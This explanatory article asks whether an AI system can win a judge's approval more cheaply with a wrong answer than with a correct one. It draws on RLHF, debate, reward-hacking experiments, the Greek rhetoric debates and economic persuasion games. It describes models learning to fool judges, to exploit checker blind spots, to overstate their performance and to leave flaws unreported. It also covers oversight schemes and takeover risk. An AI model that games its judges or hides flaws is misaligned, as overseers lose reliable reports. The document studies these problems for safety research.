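# Whether it is easier to convince a judge than to be correct

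## What it means for convincing to be easier than being correct

Developers train many AI systems by rewarding them when a judge approves of their answers. The judge may be a person, another AI model or a checking program, and it makes mistakes. A system in training can therefore earn its reward either by giving a correct answer that the judge recognises as correct or by giving a wrong answer that the judge mistakes for correct. Researchers disagree about which is easier, and about whether wrong answers become easier to pass off as correct when AI systems become more capable than the judges that score them. This affects how far anyone can trust such a system on questions that nobody can check independently.

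Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained a small language model on school arithmetic, with a larger language model as the judge. The judge saw each problem and the proposed solution, but no answer key, and answered yes or no to whether the final answer was correct. The more strongly it leaned towards yes, the larger the reward. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The small model correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 and wrote down the sum, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The judge scored the solution 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1 and accepted it.

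Here the small model is the generator, which produces an answer for someone else to judge. It is also part of an optimizer, meaning any generator, or training process behind one, that searches for the output the judge rewards most. Anyone who can add will catch this mistake, but the same thing can happen with a question where no one can catch the mistake.

### Training from feedback

The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes. People rate a set of the model's outputs. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those ratings, and a learning algorithm then adjusts the first model until its outputs score higher with the reward model. This involves three different quantities: whether the output is correct (which may take experts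 with unlimited time to establish), the rating a hurried person gives it, and the rating the reward model predicts a person would give. Usually only the predicted rating enters the training. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model does the rating. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) collected eight separate verdicts on each solution from a judge model and used the share of approvals as the reward, so six approvals gave a reward of 0.75.

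Kenton and colleagues used mathematics problems with known answers so that they could measure accuracy, but they kept those answers out of the judge-based training. They reasoned that a developer with an answer key would train on it directly and not need a judge. Judges are needed for tasks without an answer key, such as summarizing a very long document or doing open-ended research, where the judge's verdict is the only training signal. Developers can't tell from the verdicts alone whether training is working, because the approval rate would rise whether the generator was improving or just getting better at bluffing.

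*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how well a person can perform or judge them. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and can judge others on sight without being able to perform them, such as a robot's backflip. In the hardest group, an answer may have a flaw too subtle for the person to detect without help. Incorrect answers that still convince the person fall mostly in this group.

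### Four outcomes of a verdict

An answer is right or wrong, and the judge accepts or rejects it. That gives four outcomes, and two rates describe how well the judge separates them. The true-positive rate is the share of right answers that the judge accepts. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Before training began, Wang set the judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of right answers, and at that setting it accepted about 22% of the small model's wrong ones. Suppose a generator gives 100 answers, 60 of them right, to a judge with those rates:

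| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | 48 (true positives) | 12 (false negatives) |
| **Answer is wrong** | 9 (false positives) | 31 (true negatives) |

The judge passes 57 answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) defines the judge–truth gap as the pass rate minus the true accuracy. Here the gap is only −3 points because the judge's two kinds of error, accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones, nearly cancel. Roughly one in six of the answers it accepts is wrong.

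Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that, in training, a false positive teaches the generator that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false negative only withholds reward from a good answer. Most of the dispute is about false positives, where a false answer convinces the judge.

### Comparing the effort

For a given question, judge and generator, convincing is easier than being correct when the generator can produce a wrong answer that the judge accepts with less effort than it needs to produce a correct answer that the judge accepts. Effort can mean attempts, computing time, training steps or a person's hours. A correct answer that the judge rejects does not count as a success for the generator.

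The simplest generator just guesses repeatedly until the judge says yes. Write *a* for its chance of being right on one attempt. On average it then needs

- 1 / (*a* × true-positive rate) attempts to get a correct answer accepted, and
- 1 / ((1 − *a*) × false-positive rate) attempts to get a wrong answer accepted.

With Wang's rates and a generator that is right 60% of the time, it takes about 2 attempts to convince the judge of the truth and about 11 to convince it of a falsehood. On a harder question, which the generator gets right once in fifty tries, the truth takes more than 60 attempts and a falsehood fewer than 5, even though the judge is no worse. At these rates, a falsehood starts to take fewer attempts than the truth when the generator's accuracy falls to a little above one in five.

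This arithmetic assumes that the judge does as well on hard questions as on easy ones, which is probably generous. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, describes a checker that rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of correct responses to the hardest. Rejections like these make correct answers harder to get accepted on the problems where they are already hard to produce. Real optimizers also learn from each verdict, so they do better than random guessing. Some researchers argue that this increasingly favours falsehood as generators become more capable than their judges.

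A system can convince a judge of something false without intending to deceive. An optimizer settles on whichever accepted output is easiest to reach, and if that output is false, it looks like deception whether or not anything in the system represents it that way. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimization loop whose judge was sensitive to keywords. Nothing in the loop's history pointed to that weakness, but the loop found it because copying the right phrases was an easier way to score than being precise. Wen and colleagues call the equivalent effect on human raters "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended".

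Being correct can also be easier than convincing a judge of a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues instructed a generator to give wrong answers and then trained it for the judge's approval, but it began to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. They suggest that solving the problems was the easier way to win.

### Four senses of "easier"

People who say that convincing is easier than being correct may mean that, compared with acceptable truths, convincing falsehoods are more numerous, easier to find, easier to maintain under questioning, or reinforced more by training. It is not safe to infer one of these claims from another.

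A judge may accept many falsehoods that are practically impossible to find. A hash function, for example, turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint of, say, 256 bits. There are far more possible files than fingerprints, so many different contracts must share one, and a judge who compares only fingerprints would let a swindler swap any of these contracts for another. But if the function is a good one, the swindler would have to try about 2¹²⁸ contracts to find such a pair, which no computer can do. Cryptographers deliberately build on this difference. *Computationally Sound Proofs* (Micali, 2000) defines a kind of short, quickly checkable proof for which "proofs" of false statements may well exist but are practically impossible to find. Counting the falsehoods a judge would accept is therefore of little use without knowing how an optimizer would search for them.

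A falsehood can also be easy to find but hard to defend. The small model produced its false total of 31 pictures with no extra effort, and the judge accepted it. The judge in that experiment could not ask questions. If it had asked for 5 + 8 + 28 one step at a time, the model would have had to give up the total or defend a second false sum.

Reinforcement is the least obvious of the four. The learning algorithms in these experiments typically have the model answer a question several times and compare each reward with the average for that question. Training therefore favours right answers if their average reward is higher than that of wrong ones. If the judge's mistakes are random, this depends on the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, known as Youden's index. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that learning moves towards the truth when the index is positive and away from it when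 it is negative. In the earlier example, where the generator gets the question right once in fifty tries, accepted wrong answers outnumber accepted right ones by about thirteen to one. But the average reward is 0.80 for a right answer and 0.22 for a wrong one, so training still favours the right answer, provided the generator tries often enough to find it.

Experiments with random errors mostly support this. In one set of runs in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), unit tests graded the model's programs, and the researchers corrupted the grades at random. Raising the false-positive rate from 5% to 50%, with the false-negative rate held at 5%, lowered the peak score only from 0.892 to 0.878. The wrong programs that were marked correct got that grade by chance, so they gave the model nothing it could learn to repeat.

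A judge that makes few errors can still do great harm if a model can learn to exploit them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal sums with a checker that was accurate except that it accepted any output containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number, and its real accuracy fell almost to zero. They found that this kind of collapse can happen even when the false-positive rate is very low at the start. So training can reinforce a convincing falsehood more than anything else, even if it is rare among the model's outputs, as long as the model occasionally produces it and can do so again.

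A consistent bias in the judge may matter much more than a single accepted falsehood, because its effects can spread to questions outside the training set. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". When a lenient judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model mostly memorised it for that one question. A judge's mistakes about a *kind* of question did spread. One strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. When the model it trained was given new questions about such capitals, it refused to answer 98% of those it had known the answer to before training.

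### One adviser, two opponents, or a judge who finds out later

How easy it is to convince a judge of a falsehood also depends on who else is advising the judge. In consultancy, the judge hears one adviser, who may be arguing for a wrong answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people answered questions about a story they could not read, with help from a consultant who had read it and whom the researchers assigned the wrong answer half of the time. The researchers meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which the adviser sometimes tries to mislead the judge. Elasky and colleagues use a milder version, open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for its own answer. The difference matters when comparing results, because an adviser who must defend an assigned falsehood will mislead the judge more often than one who argues for its own answer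 and is usually right.

In debate, two systems argue against each other before the judge. In the original design by Irving and colleagues, both state an answer and take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In other versions, one side proposes an answer and the other criticises it. Debate should make it harder to convince the judge of a false answer, because the opponent has a reason to expose it. But a true answer also faces objections, including dishonest ones, so debate helps only if it adds more difficulty for false answers than for true ones, which is an empirical question.

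One way to measure this is the truth advantage, which is how much more often a persuader succeeds for a true claim than for a false one, other things equal. It compares success rates when both sides have the same means, rather than the effort each side needs to succeed. Irving and colleagues made an early measurement using a program that judged handwritten digits from a few visible pixels. Two players saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six pixels revealed in total, the honest player won 88.9% of the games, even though the liar could try all nine false digits and needed only one to work. However, neither player could fake a pixel, and few real arguments have evidence that reliable.

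A judge can penalize a falsehood they first accepted, but only if the truth comes out before they give their rating and they get to see it. For example, a customer who rates a shop's advice after a month with the product can draw on that experience, which a customer rating it at the till can't do. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes hindsight from foresight in this way, and proposes showing raters a simulation of what happens next before they give their rating. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who observe only part of what a system has done. It proves that under certain conditions RLHF is guaranteed to produce a system that makes its performance look better than it was, spends effort on impressing the rater, or does both.

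## The old case that truth persuades more easily, and the reply from rhetoric

Greek philosophers were already arguing in the fourth century BC about whether truth has an advantage in persuasion. Aristotle argues in the *Rhetoric*, his treatise on public speaking, that it does. Near the start of Book I he writes that true and just things have "a natural tendency to prevail over their opposites". A trained speaker can argue either side of a question, but the facts don't support both sides equally well, and Aristotle thinks the true side is nearly always easier to prove and believe. He also thinks people have enough of an instinct for the truth that they usually reach it.

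Aristotle knew that the truth often loses. When judges decide wrongly, he blames the speakers who had the better case and argued it badly, and he gives this as a reason for honest people to study rhetoric. In the same chapter he allows for two other causes. Some audiences can't follow instruction, so even a speaker with exact knowledge won't convince them. A speaker may also work on the judge's anger, envy or pity, which Aristotle compares to warping a carpenter's rule before using it. His claim that truth persuades more easily therefore applies to competent speakers and a judge whose emotions nobody has manipulated. Real trials are a poor test of this claim, since its defenders can blame any defeat of the truth on a bad speaker. Modern experiments avoid this problem by giving the same persuader both true and false claims to argue.

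### An audience that cannot tell

In Plato's *Gorgias*, written some decades earlier, Gorgias, a famous teacher of rhetoric, takes the opposite view. He boasts that he has visited patients with his brother, a doctor, and talked them into medicine or surgery when the doctor could not. He adds that if an orator and a doctor competed before an assembly for the post of city physician, the orator would get it. Gorgias thus credits the same skill with persuading patients of something true, that they need the treatment, and an assembly of something false, that the orator is the better physician.

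Plato then has Gorgias concede to Socrates that an orator is more convincing than a doctor before a crowd, meaning people ignorant of medicine, but not before people who know the subject. So the orator's advantage depends on the audience knowing less than the expert.

In Gorgias's view, an orator has to learn only one skill, how to seem to the ignorant to know more than the experts. With it he can compete with the professionals in every field without studying any of them, which Gorgias calls a great comfort. This may be the earliest clear statement that convincing is easier than being correct. The more subjects the speaker has to cover, the more work he saves.

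### Whether a deceiver needs to know the truth

Plato's *Phaedrus* contains an argument that deception is not so cheap. Phaedrus has heard that an orator needs to know only what will seem just to the multitude, since persuasion comes from what seems true. Socrates replies in steps:

1. To deceive people is to lead them from the truth to its opposite.
2. They would notice a big jump, so the deceiver takes small steps between things that resemble each other.
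3. To choose those steps, the deceiver must know exactly how alike the things are.
4. Nobody can know how closely something resembles the truth without knowing the truth.

If this is right, a skilled deceiver has to find the truth and then do extra work to hide it, so a falsehood could never take less effort than the truth.

The argument applies to deceivers who plan the whole deception and take care not to fool themselves, but not to someone who tries one claim after another until the audience accepts one. The optimization loop that learned to copy a judge's favoured phrases didn't need information about which answers were right. Socrates himself gives an example in which one man persuades another to buy a donkey as a horse when neither knows what a horse is. Where the argument does hold, it implies that whoever knows a subject best is also best placed to deceive others about it. Socrates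 adds that people are easiest to deceive about things they already disagree on, such as justice, and hardest to deceive about things like iron and silver.

### Adding an opponent

John Milton wrote *Areopagitica* (1644) against an order of the English Parliament that required a licence for every book. He argued that the best way to suppress a falsehood is to refute it, and asked "who ever knew Truth put to the worse in a free and open encounter?" Unlike Aristotle, who relied on the advocate of truth to argue well, Milton relies on someone replying to the falsehood, and his claim is only about contests in which people are free to reply.

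Mill and Milton disagree less than their often-contrasted quotations suggest, because Milton's phrase "free and open" rules out the persecution Mill was writing about. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill called it a "pleasant falsehood" that truth always triumphs over persecution. He wrote that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. He thought people are no more zealous for truth than for error, and that heavy enough penalties will usually stop either from spreading. Truth's advantage, according to Mill, is that people keep rediscovering it until it reappears at a time when it can survive, which may take centuries.

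Mill's remarks on free discussion bear more directly on judges. He conceded that open argument often makes partisans more extreme, and thought it mainly helps the calmer bystander with no stake in the result. He also thought people must hear opposing arguments from those who believe them and will do their utmost to defend them, not just from their own teachers. By that standard, an adviser's summary of the other side is a poor substitute for hearing from an opponent.

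### Weapons that work for either side

In the Slate Star Codex post *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander sorts methods of persuasion by whether they favour the side that is right. Symmetric weapons, such as violence, rhetoric and documentaries, work equally well for both sides. A health institute can film a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film a man whose cancer came from asbestos. If both hire good film-makers, Alexander expects both films to convince, whatever the facts are. An asymmetric weapon, such as logical debate, works better for the side that is right. He sets strict conditions for such a debate: both people want to be there, respect each other, stick to an agreed question and have no audience keeping score.

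A symmetric weapon works equally well for true and false claims, but the two aren't equally easy to produce. On hard questions, a generator that guesses produces far more wrong answers than right ones, so a judge will accept as many right answers as wrong ones only if the right ones are considerably more persuasive.

Logic may not favor the truth much when the listener doesn't know the subject. In an older essay, *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Alexander recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric rewriting of ancient history and finding it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals.

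The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier is more optimistic about listeners. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues from evolution that if people believed whatever they heard, speakers would exploit them, and they would do better to stop listening. Since people still listen to each other, they must have ways of filtering out most harmful claims. Mercier calls these open vigilance. People compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the reasons for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. He points out that propaganda, advertising and election campaigns mostly fail to change minds, and work best when they tell people what they already think. Many false beliefs also have little effect on behaviour. Of the people who said they believed a Washington pizzeria was hiding a child-abuse ring, one turned up with a gun, while others left one-star reviews.

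Mercier's evidence suggests that people accept false claims less often than pessimists assume, but this doesn't show that true claims persuade more easily than false ones. Someone who distrusts everyone will reject both. Mercier thinks people go wrong more often by rejecting good information than by accepting bad. Judging claims by their plausibility can also favour the wrong side. He notes that bloodletting seemed sensible to people in many cultures, while vaccination strikes many as strange.

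### A proof for claims that can be checked

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts worked out when a decision maker can learn the truth from people who all want to influence the decision. They studied persuasion games, which Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) describes as games where sellers try to influence buyers with verifiable information. In such a game, a speaker may be vague or leave things out but can't state anything false. Milgrom's example is a furnace salesman whose chart shows that his model costs less over its lifetime than some competing models. The chart can be accurate even if the salesman chose which competitors to include.

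Suppose a product has a quality of 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely. The seller knows the quality, wants the buyer's estimate to be as high as possible, and can prove any true statement about it, such as "at least 2" or "exactly 3".

A sceptical buyer can learn the truth from this seller alone. If all sellers kept quiet, the buyer would expect the average quality, 2.5, so a seller with quality 4 does better by proving it. The buyer then expects an average of 2 from those who stay silent, so sellers with quality 3 prove theirs as well. That lowers the expected average to 1.5, so sellers with quality 2 do the same, and the buyer can treat silence as an admission of quality 1. Economists call this unraveling. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) explains that it may stop early if the buyer only says yes or no, because a good seller doesn't mind looking the same as some worse ones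 if the buyer will buy anyway. A judge that only accepts or rejects is in much the same position.

An unsophisticated buyer doesn't reason about silence. This buyer takes each statement at face value and averages over whatever qualities it leaves open, so a lone seller can mislead with a true statement. Milgrom and Roberts showed that an opponent can fix this. Add a rival who also knows the quality, can also prove any true statement, and wants the estimate to be as low as possible. Suppose the quality is 2:

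1. The seller proves "at least 2". This leaves 2, 3 and 4, and the buyer's estimate is 3.
2. An estimate that high hurts the rival, who proves "at most 2".
3. Only 2 is left, and the buyer is right.

The same reasoning works for any quality and any pair of statements. The true quality always remains among the possibilities, because neither side can state a falsehood. If the buyer's estimate is too high, the rival gains by proving the exact quality, and if it is too low, the seller does. The two sides can therefore settle only on a correct estimate. Any method of guessing will do, provided the buyer believes a proof on seeing one. The buyer doesn't need to know what either side wants, or even how to average.

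Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) summarise the general condition in *Competition in Persuasion*: whatever the truth is, at least one speaker must want it known. Having several speakers isn't enough, because two dealers who both profit from a high estimate would both stay vague, and the unsophisticated buyer would be no better off.

If both sides can now say anything without penalty, the seller will say 4 whatever the quality is, and the rival will say 1. A buyer who averages the two claims will estimate 2.5 every time. A cleverer rule won't help, because if some statement raises the estimate, the seller will make it about bad products as well as good ones, and the buyer will learn nothing from it.

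*Competition in costly talk* (Vaccari, 2023) analyses the cases in between, where speakers can lie but lose more by telling bigger lies. Two opposed speakers sometimes tell the truth and sometimes exaggerate, and the listener learns something but still makes mistakes. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) finds that adding a speaker with the opposite bias helps the listener if that speaker loses enough by lying. Otherwise, the second speaker may not help much. A very sceptical listener can do better with one biased speaker than with two. The game of revealing a handwritten digit's pixels is at the verifiable end of this range.

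### What a truth advantage depends on

The case for truth rests on four premises:

1. There is more evidence for a true claim than for a false one.
2. The listener can weigh that evidence.
3. Someone who knows better will object to a falsehood.
4. The listener has time to hear the matter out.

The teachers of rhetoric in Plato's dialogues deny that the evidence favours truth. In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates describes an example from one of them, Tisias, in which a weak but brave man beats up and robs a strong coward. Tisias advises both men to lie in court. The weak man should ask how someone his size could have attacked someone so big, which is a better argument than any true one he could give. True evidence can also mislead. Alexander mentions tobacco companies that paid for accurate research into every cause of lung disease except smoking.

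Gorgias denies that listeners can weigh the evidence, at least when they aren't experts, and Alexander's experience with Velikovsky suggests the same. Mercier argues that they can weigh it on ordinary matters. Milgrom and Roberts assume much less ability, since their buyer only has to recognise a proof, but few disputed questions have proofs that simple.

Mill denies that someone will always object, because penalties can silence the people who would. Objectors may also lack the means or the motive. Gentzkow and Kamenica imagine two companies, each selling a drug that has a 20% chance of being highly effective for any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if they think the drug is more likely than not to be highly effective. If both companies let patients find out whether each drug is highly effective for them, each company sells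 to 34% of patients. If neither does, each sells to 25%. But if only one does, it sells to 20% and its rival sells to 40%, so neither discloses. Patients would learn the truth if each company could test the other's drug, because each would then gain by exposing its rival. The model also assumes that no speaker can hide the others' evidence among useless messages.

The premise that there is enough time for truth to persuade has the fewest defenders. In the *Gorgias*, Socrates says that the orator in a law court persuades without teaching because nobody could teach a large crowd about such weighty matters in a short time. Alexander compares productive debate to months of psychotherapy, with each conversation taking a person only part of the way. Mill's truths may have to wait centuries to be rediscovered, which is too long for a judge who must give a verdict today.

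## The argument that falsehood becomes cheaper as generators outgrow their judges

Judges of AI systems usually have to give their verdicts quickly, and the work they judge is getting harder. Some AI safety researchers argue that wrong answers will therefore become the cheapest way to earn approval. The argument has four premises:

1. Training rewards outputs that the judge accepts, whether or not they are true.
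2. The effort of being correct rises with the difficulty of the task.
3. The effort of convincing the judge of something false depends mainly on the judge, and much less on the task.
4. Judges improve more slowly than the tasks get harder.

If all four hold, then beyond some level of difficulty the cheapest output that the judge accepts is wrong. The costs in this table are invented, and stand for hours of computing time:

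| Task | Correct answer that the judge accepts | Wrong answer that the judge accepts | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | 1 | 20 | Correct |
| **Medium** | 15 | 25 | Correct |
| **Hard** | 400 | 30 | Wrong |

A correct answer takes 400 times as much effort on the hard task as on the easy one, while a convincing false answer takes only 1.5 times as much. Gorgias claimed that orators saved effort in the same way, because they could learn one skill and use it on every subject.

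Jan Leike, who worked on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) at OpenAI and now leads a team at Anthropic, accepts much of this argument. In his 2023 talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he drew a graph with one line for the difficulty of AI systems' tasks, which keeps rising, and another for the difficulty people can reliably evaluate, which does not. He expected RLHF to start failing where the two lines cross. But he thinks judges with the right help can evaluate tasks well beyond that difficulty.

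### Rewards, and generators that improve at everything

Few people dispute that training rewards models for answers the judge accepts. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted. But developers also train models on tasks with known answers, and the habits models learn there may carry over to tasks where the reward depends only on a judge's verdict.

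Harder tasks take more effort to get right, but a stronger generator also needs less effort to find the correct answer. If it becomes ten times better at both solving problems and bluffing, the hours in the table all fall by the same factor, and the wrong answer to the hard task still takes less time. If it instead becomes forty times better at solving problems and only twice as good at bluffing, the correct answer to the hard task takes 10 hours, compared with 15 for the wrong one.

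A growing capability gap can therefore favour the truth, as long as the tasks stay the same. They probably won't, because developers will use the stronger generator on problems that were previously out of reach. A task that would have taken the old generator 4,000 hours takes the new one 100, and if 20 hours is enough to produce a falsehood the judge will accept, the wrong answer again takes less work. So the argument holds only if the tasks get harder and solving them still takes much more work than bluffing.

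### Whether evaluation is easier than generation

Leike's main reason for optimism is that evaluating work takes less effort than producing it. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he points out that football fans can see who is winning without being able to play, and that comparing smartphones is much easier than building a better one. He also cites most computer scientists' belief that some problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, are much harder to solve than to check.

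John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that the intuition that checking is easier than generating comes from a biased sample, since solutions to problems in NP are easy to check by definition. Outside NP, checking can be harder. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will.

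Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, replied that the judge doesn't need such a method. A judge who asked for a program that stops and received one whose behaviour depended on an unsolved problem could say "try again". This is a good answer to the claim that convincing depends mainly on the judge's weaknesses, because a judge can refuse anything that lacks evidence. Leike similarly argued that wrongly rejecting good proposals matters much less than accepting bad ones, since more computing time can make up for the rejections. But strictness only works if the generator can put some correct answers into a form that the judge can follow. On the hardest tasks, the judge may reject everything.

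Wentworth is also less impressed by consumer goods. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he expects that if he researched something he had bought for his house in depth, he would usually find it was bad in ways he had never noticed. Leike concedes that nutritional supplements have a similar problem. Buyers would need laboratory equipment to evaluate them, and the market is full of products that don't contain what is listed on the label.

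Leike's evidence about research comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing one takes about 12. Yet separate committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would still agree more than 60% of the time. Committees can also agree and be wrong, and most people who submit papers aren't looking for false results that reviewers would miss.

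Even if Leike is right that evaluating takes less effort than doing the work, the judge may still be fooled. Leike compares the judge's effort with the generator's, whereas the argument about falsehood compares the effort the generator needs to be correct with the effort it needs to convince the judge of something false. Suppose reviewers need 12 hours to assess a paper that took 1,000 hours of honest work. Reviewing the paper takes far less time than producing it, but if a fabricated paper takes 50 hours and gets past the reviewers, fabrication is still easier than research.

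Wentworth raised this problem in the comments on Leike's earlier post, *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022). Leike had proposed building an AI system just good enough at alignment research to speed up the rest of it, with people evaluating its work. Wentworth replied that selecting proposals that look promising to a reviewer also selects proposals that fool the reviewer. His main reason was that he thought only a small fraction of the proposals that look good are good. Christiano doubted that counting could settle the question, because the same reasoning would apply to human researchers, and it isn't true that nearly all of their persuasive proposals are bad.

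Christiano thought the answer depended on how long the judge has. In a short evaluation, he wrote, fooling people is obviously easier than doing good work. In a long one, with well-informed critics pointing out holes, he thought doing the work would rapidly become easier, though this would vary with the kind of work. In the table, more time and better critics would raise the time needed to produce a convincing wrong answer on the hard task from 30 hours to more than 400. He and Wentworth agreed that they differed on whether better evaluation would help much. Leike, in the same discussion, thought people would probably accept some bad proposals, and defended only the weaker claim that people with AI assistance can evaluate proposals better than they can write them.

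Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to write about the risks of superhuman AI, is more pessimistic than Wentworth. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* he argues that people can't tell by inspecting a very capable system's output whether its consequences will be good. Those consequences depend on a world that nobody fully understands, and the system may have considered options that no person would think of. If so, giving the judge more time would help very little.

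### Giving the judge help

Judges can improve as tasks get harder. Leike's example is a program too large for anyone to review reliably. A second model can point to a line and an input that makes it fail, and a person can confirm that bug far more easily than they could have found it. In an experiment he describes, people who saw a model's criticisms of a summary found 50% more flaws than people working alone. Having two systems debate each other is another way to get such criticism.

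He proposes repeating this in levels:

1. People judge the tasks that they can evaluate reliably alone, and developers train an assistant on only those tasks.
2. People use that assistant to judge harder tasks, and developers train a second assistant on these.
3. People use the second assistant to judge tasks that are harder still, and so on.

Leike says the difficulty is knowing when to trust the assistant, which will soon have to do things that people can't check directly. For example, a bug may show up only in a complicated test, which someone then has to check. An assistant might also notice flaws and not report them. Leike and his colleagues measured the gap between the flaws their models could recognise and the flaws they mentioned. It was surprisingly small, but it did not shrink in larger models.

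Leike also admits that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary work. A malicious system could plant a hidden weakness in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss it. Running suspicious code to test it may be unsafe. He thinks it could then be easier to rewrite the code from scratch than to find the flaw, so evaluation would no longer be easier than generation.

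Christiano did not expect these methods to work indefinitely either. He thought it plausible that AI systems could do a huge amount of research before there was much risk of them taking control from people, but that the risk would eventually become large. Researchers would then need something else, such as new breakthroughs or a way to reward each step of the work instead of its results.

### When only the truth can pass

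Proof checkers are the limiting case. Lean is a program that checks a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows from the steps before it. Unless Lean has a bug, it will reject an invalid proof, however persuasive the proof is. In the table, the effort needed to get a wrong answer accepted would become infinite in every row, so a wrong answer would never take less effort than a correct one, even for a harder theorem. The judge can also be far less capable than the generator.

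In November 2026 AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026) mentions a Lean proof obtained with Anthropic's model Claude in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

A proof checker such as Lean only guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, so someone has to check that the statement matches what was meant. If a translator accidentally includes two contradictory assumptions, Lean will accept a proof of anything. The statement of a famous conjecture is short and many people can read it, but the statement for a piece of software is often long. Wentworth argues that specifying exactly what a program should do is usually about as hard as writing the program, and that a security expert would distrust whatever the specification assumed. If the specification is wrong, the generator can pass Lean's check without doing what anyone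 wanted.

### Research without a score

Most research has no proof checker, but some of it can be scored with a number that anyone can measure. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, calls such work "number-go-up" tasks in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). The pseudonymous writer frmsaul thinks people could give these tasks even to AI systems they don't trust (*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, 2026). Someone still has to choose which numbers are worth raising, and some questions, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models, are hard to reduce to a number.

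AI systems already do very well on research whose results can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery, as measured by public benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and the improvements held up on a benchmark that the agents hadn't optimized for. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models worked on fixed research problems by designing one experiment after another. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert, though the uncertainty range ran from 1.15 to 4.37.

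Judging research that has no score is much harder, for people as well as models. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to rate model-written research proposals. The researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored one at least two points higher, out of five. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Almost all the other models were statistically close to guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

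The comparison is less favourable to people than it looks. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The 77% applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because a researcher had a strong preference. The models had no chance to discuss anything, and one of the benchmark's creators conceded in the online discussion of *TASTE* that it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Nobody knows which proposals would have worked, either. Still, the results support the pessimists about judges, since a hurried expert is a weak judge of research plans and current models wouldn't be much help as assistants.

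Carlsmith classifies research by how people can test its results, not by how much thought it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual achievement, but others could evaluate it by mathematics and observation. He is fairly optimistic about alignment research of this kind, which resembles biology or physics, because people have a decent record of evaluating such work and companies will have strong commercial reasons to get AI systems to do it well. He is more worried about research that experiments and formal methods can do little to test. Such research is more like philosophy or forecasting, where people's record is worse.

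Wentworth doesn't think experiments separate the two kinds of research so neatly. He looked up how long certain brain chemicals take to be reabsorbed after release and found that some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. He believes the shorter figure is actually the time the chemical takes to drift out of the gap between two cells. Repeating the experiment would still give 1 millisecond, so someone has to think of the mistaken assumption before they can test for it. Carlsmith replied that once an AI system suggested the explanation, people could probably check it.

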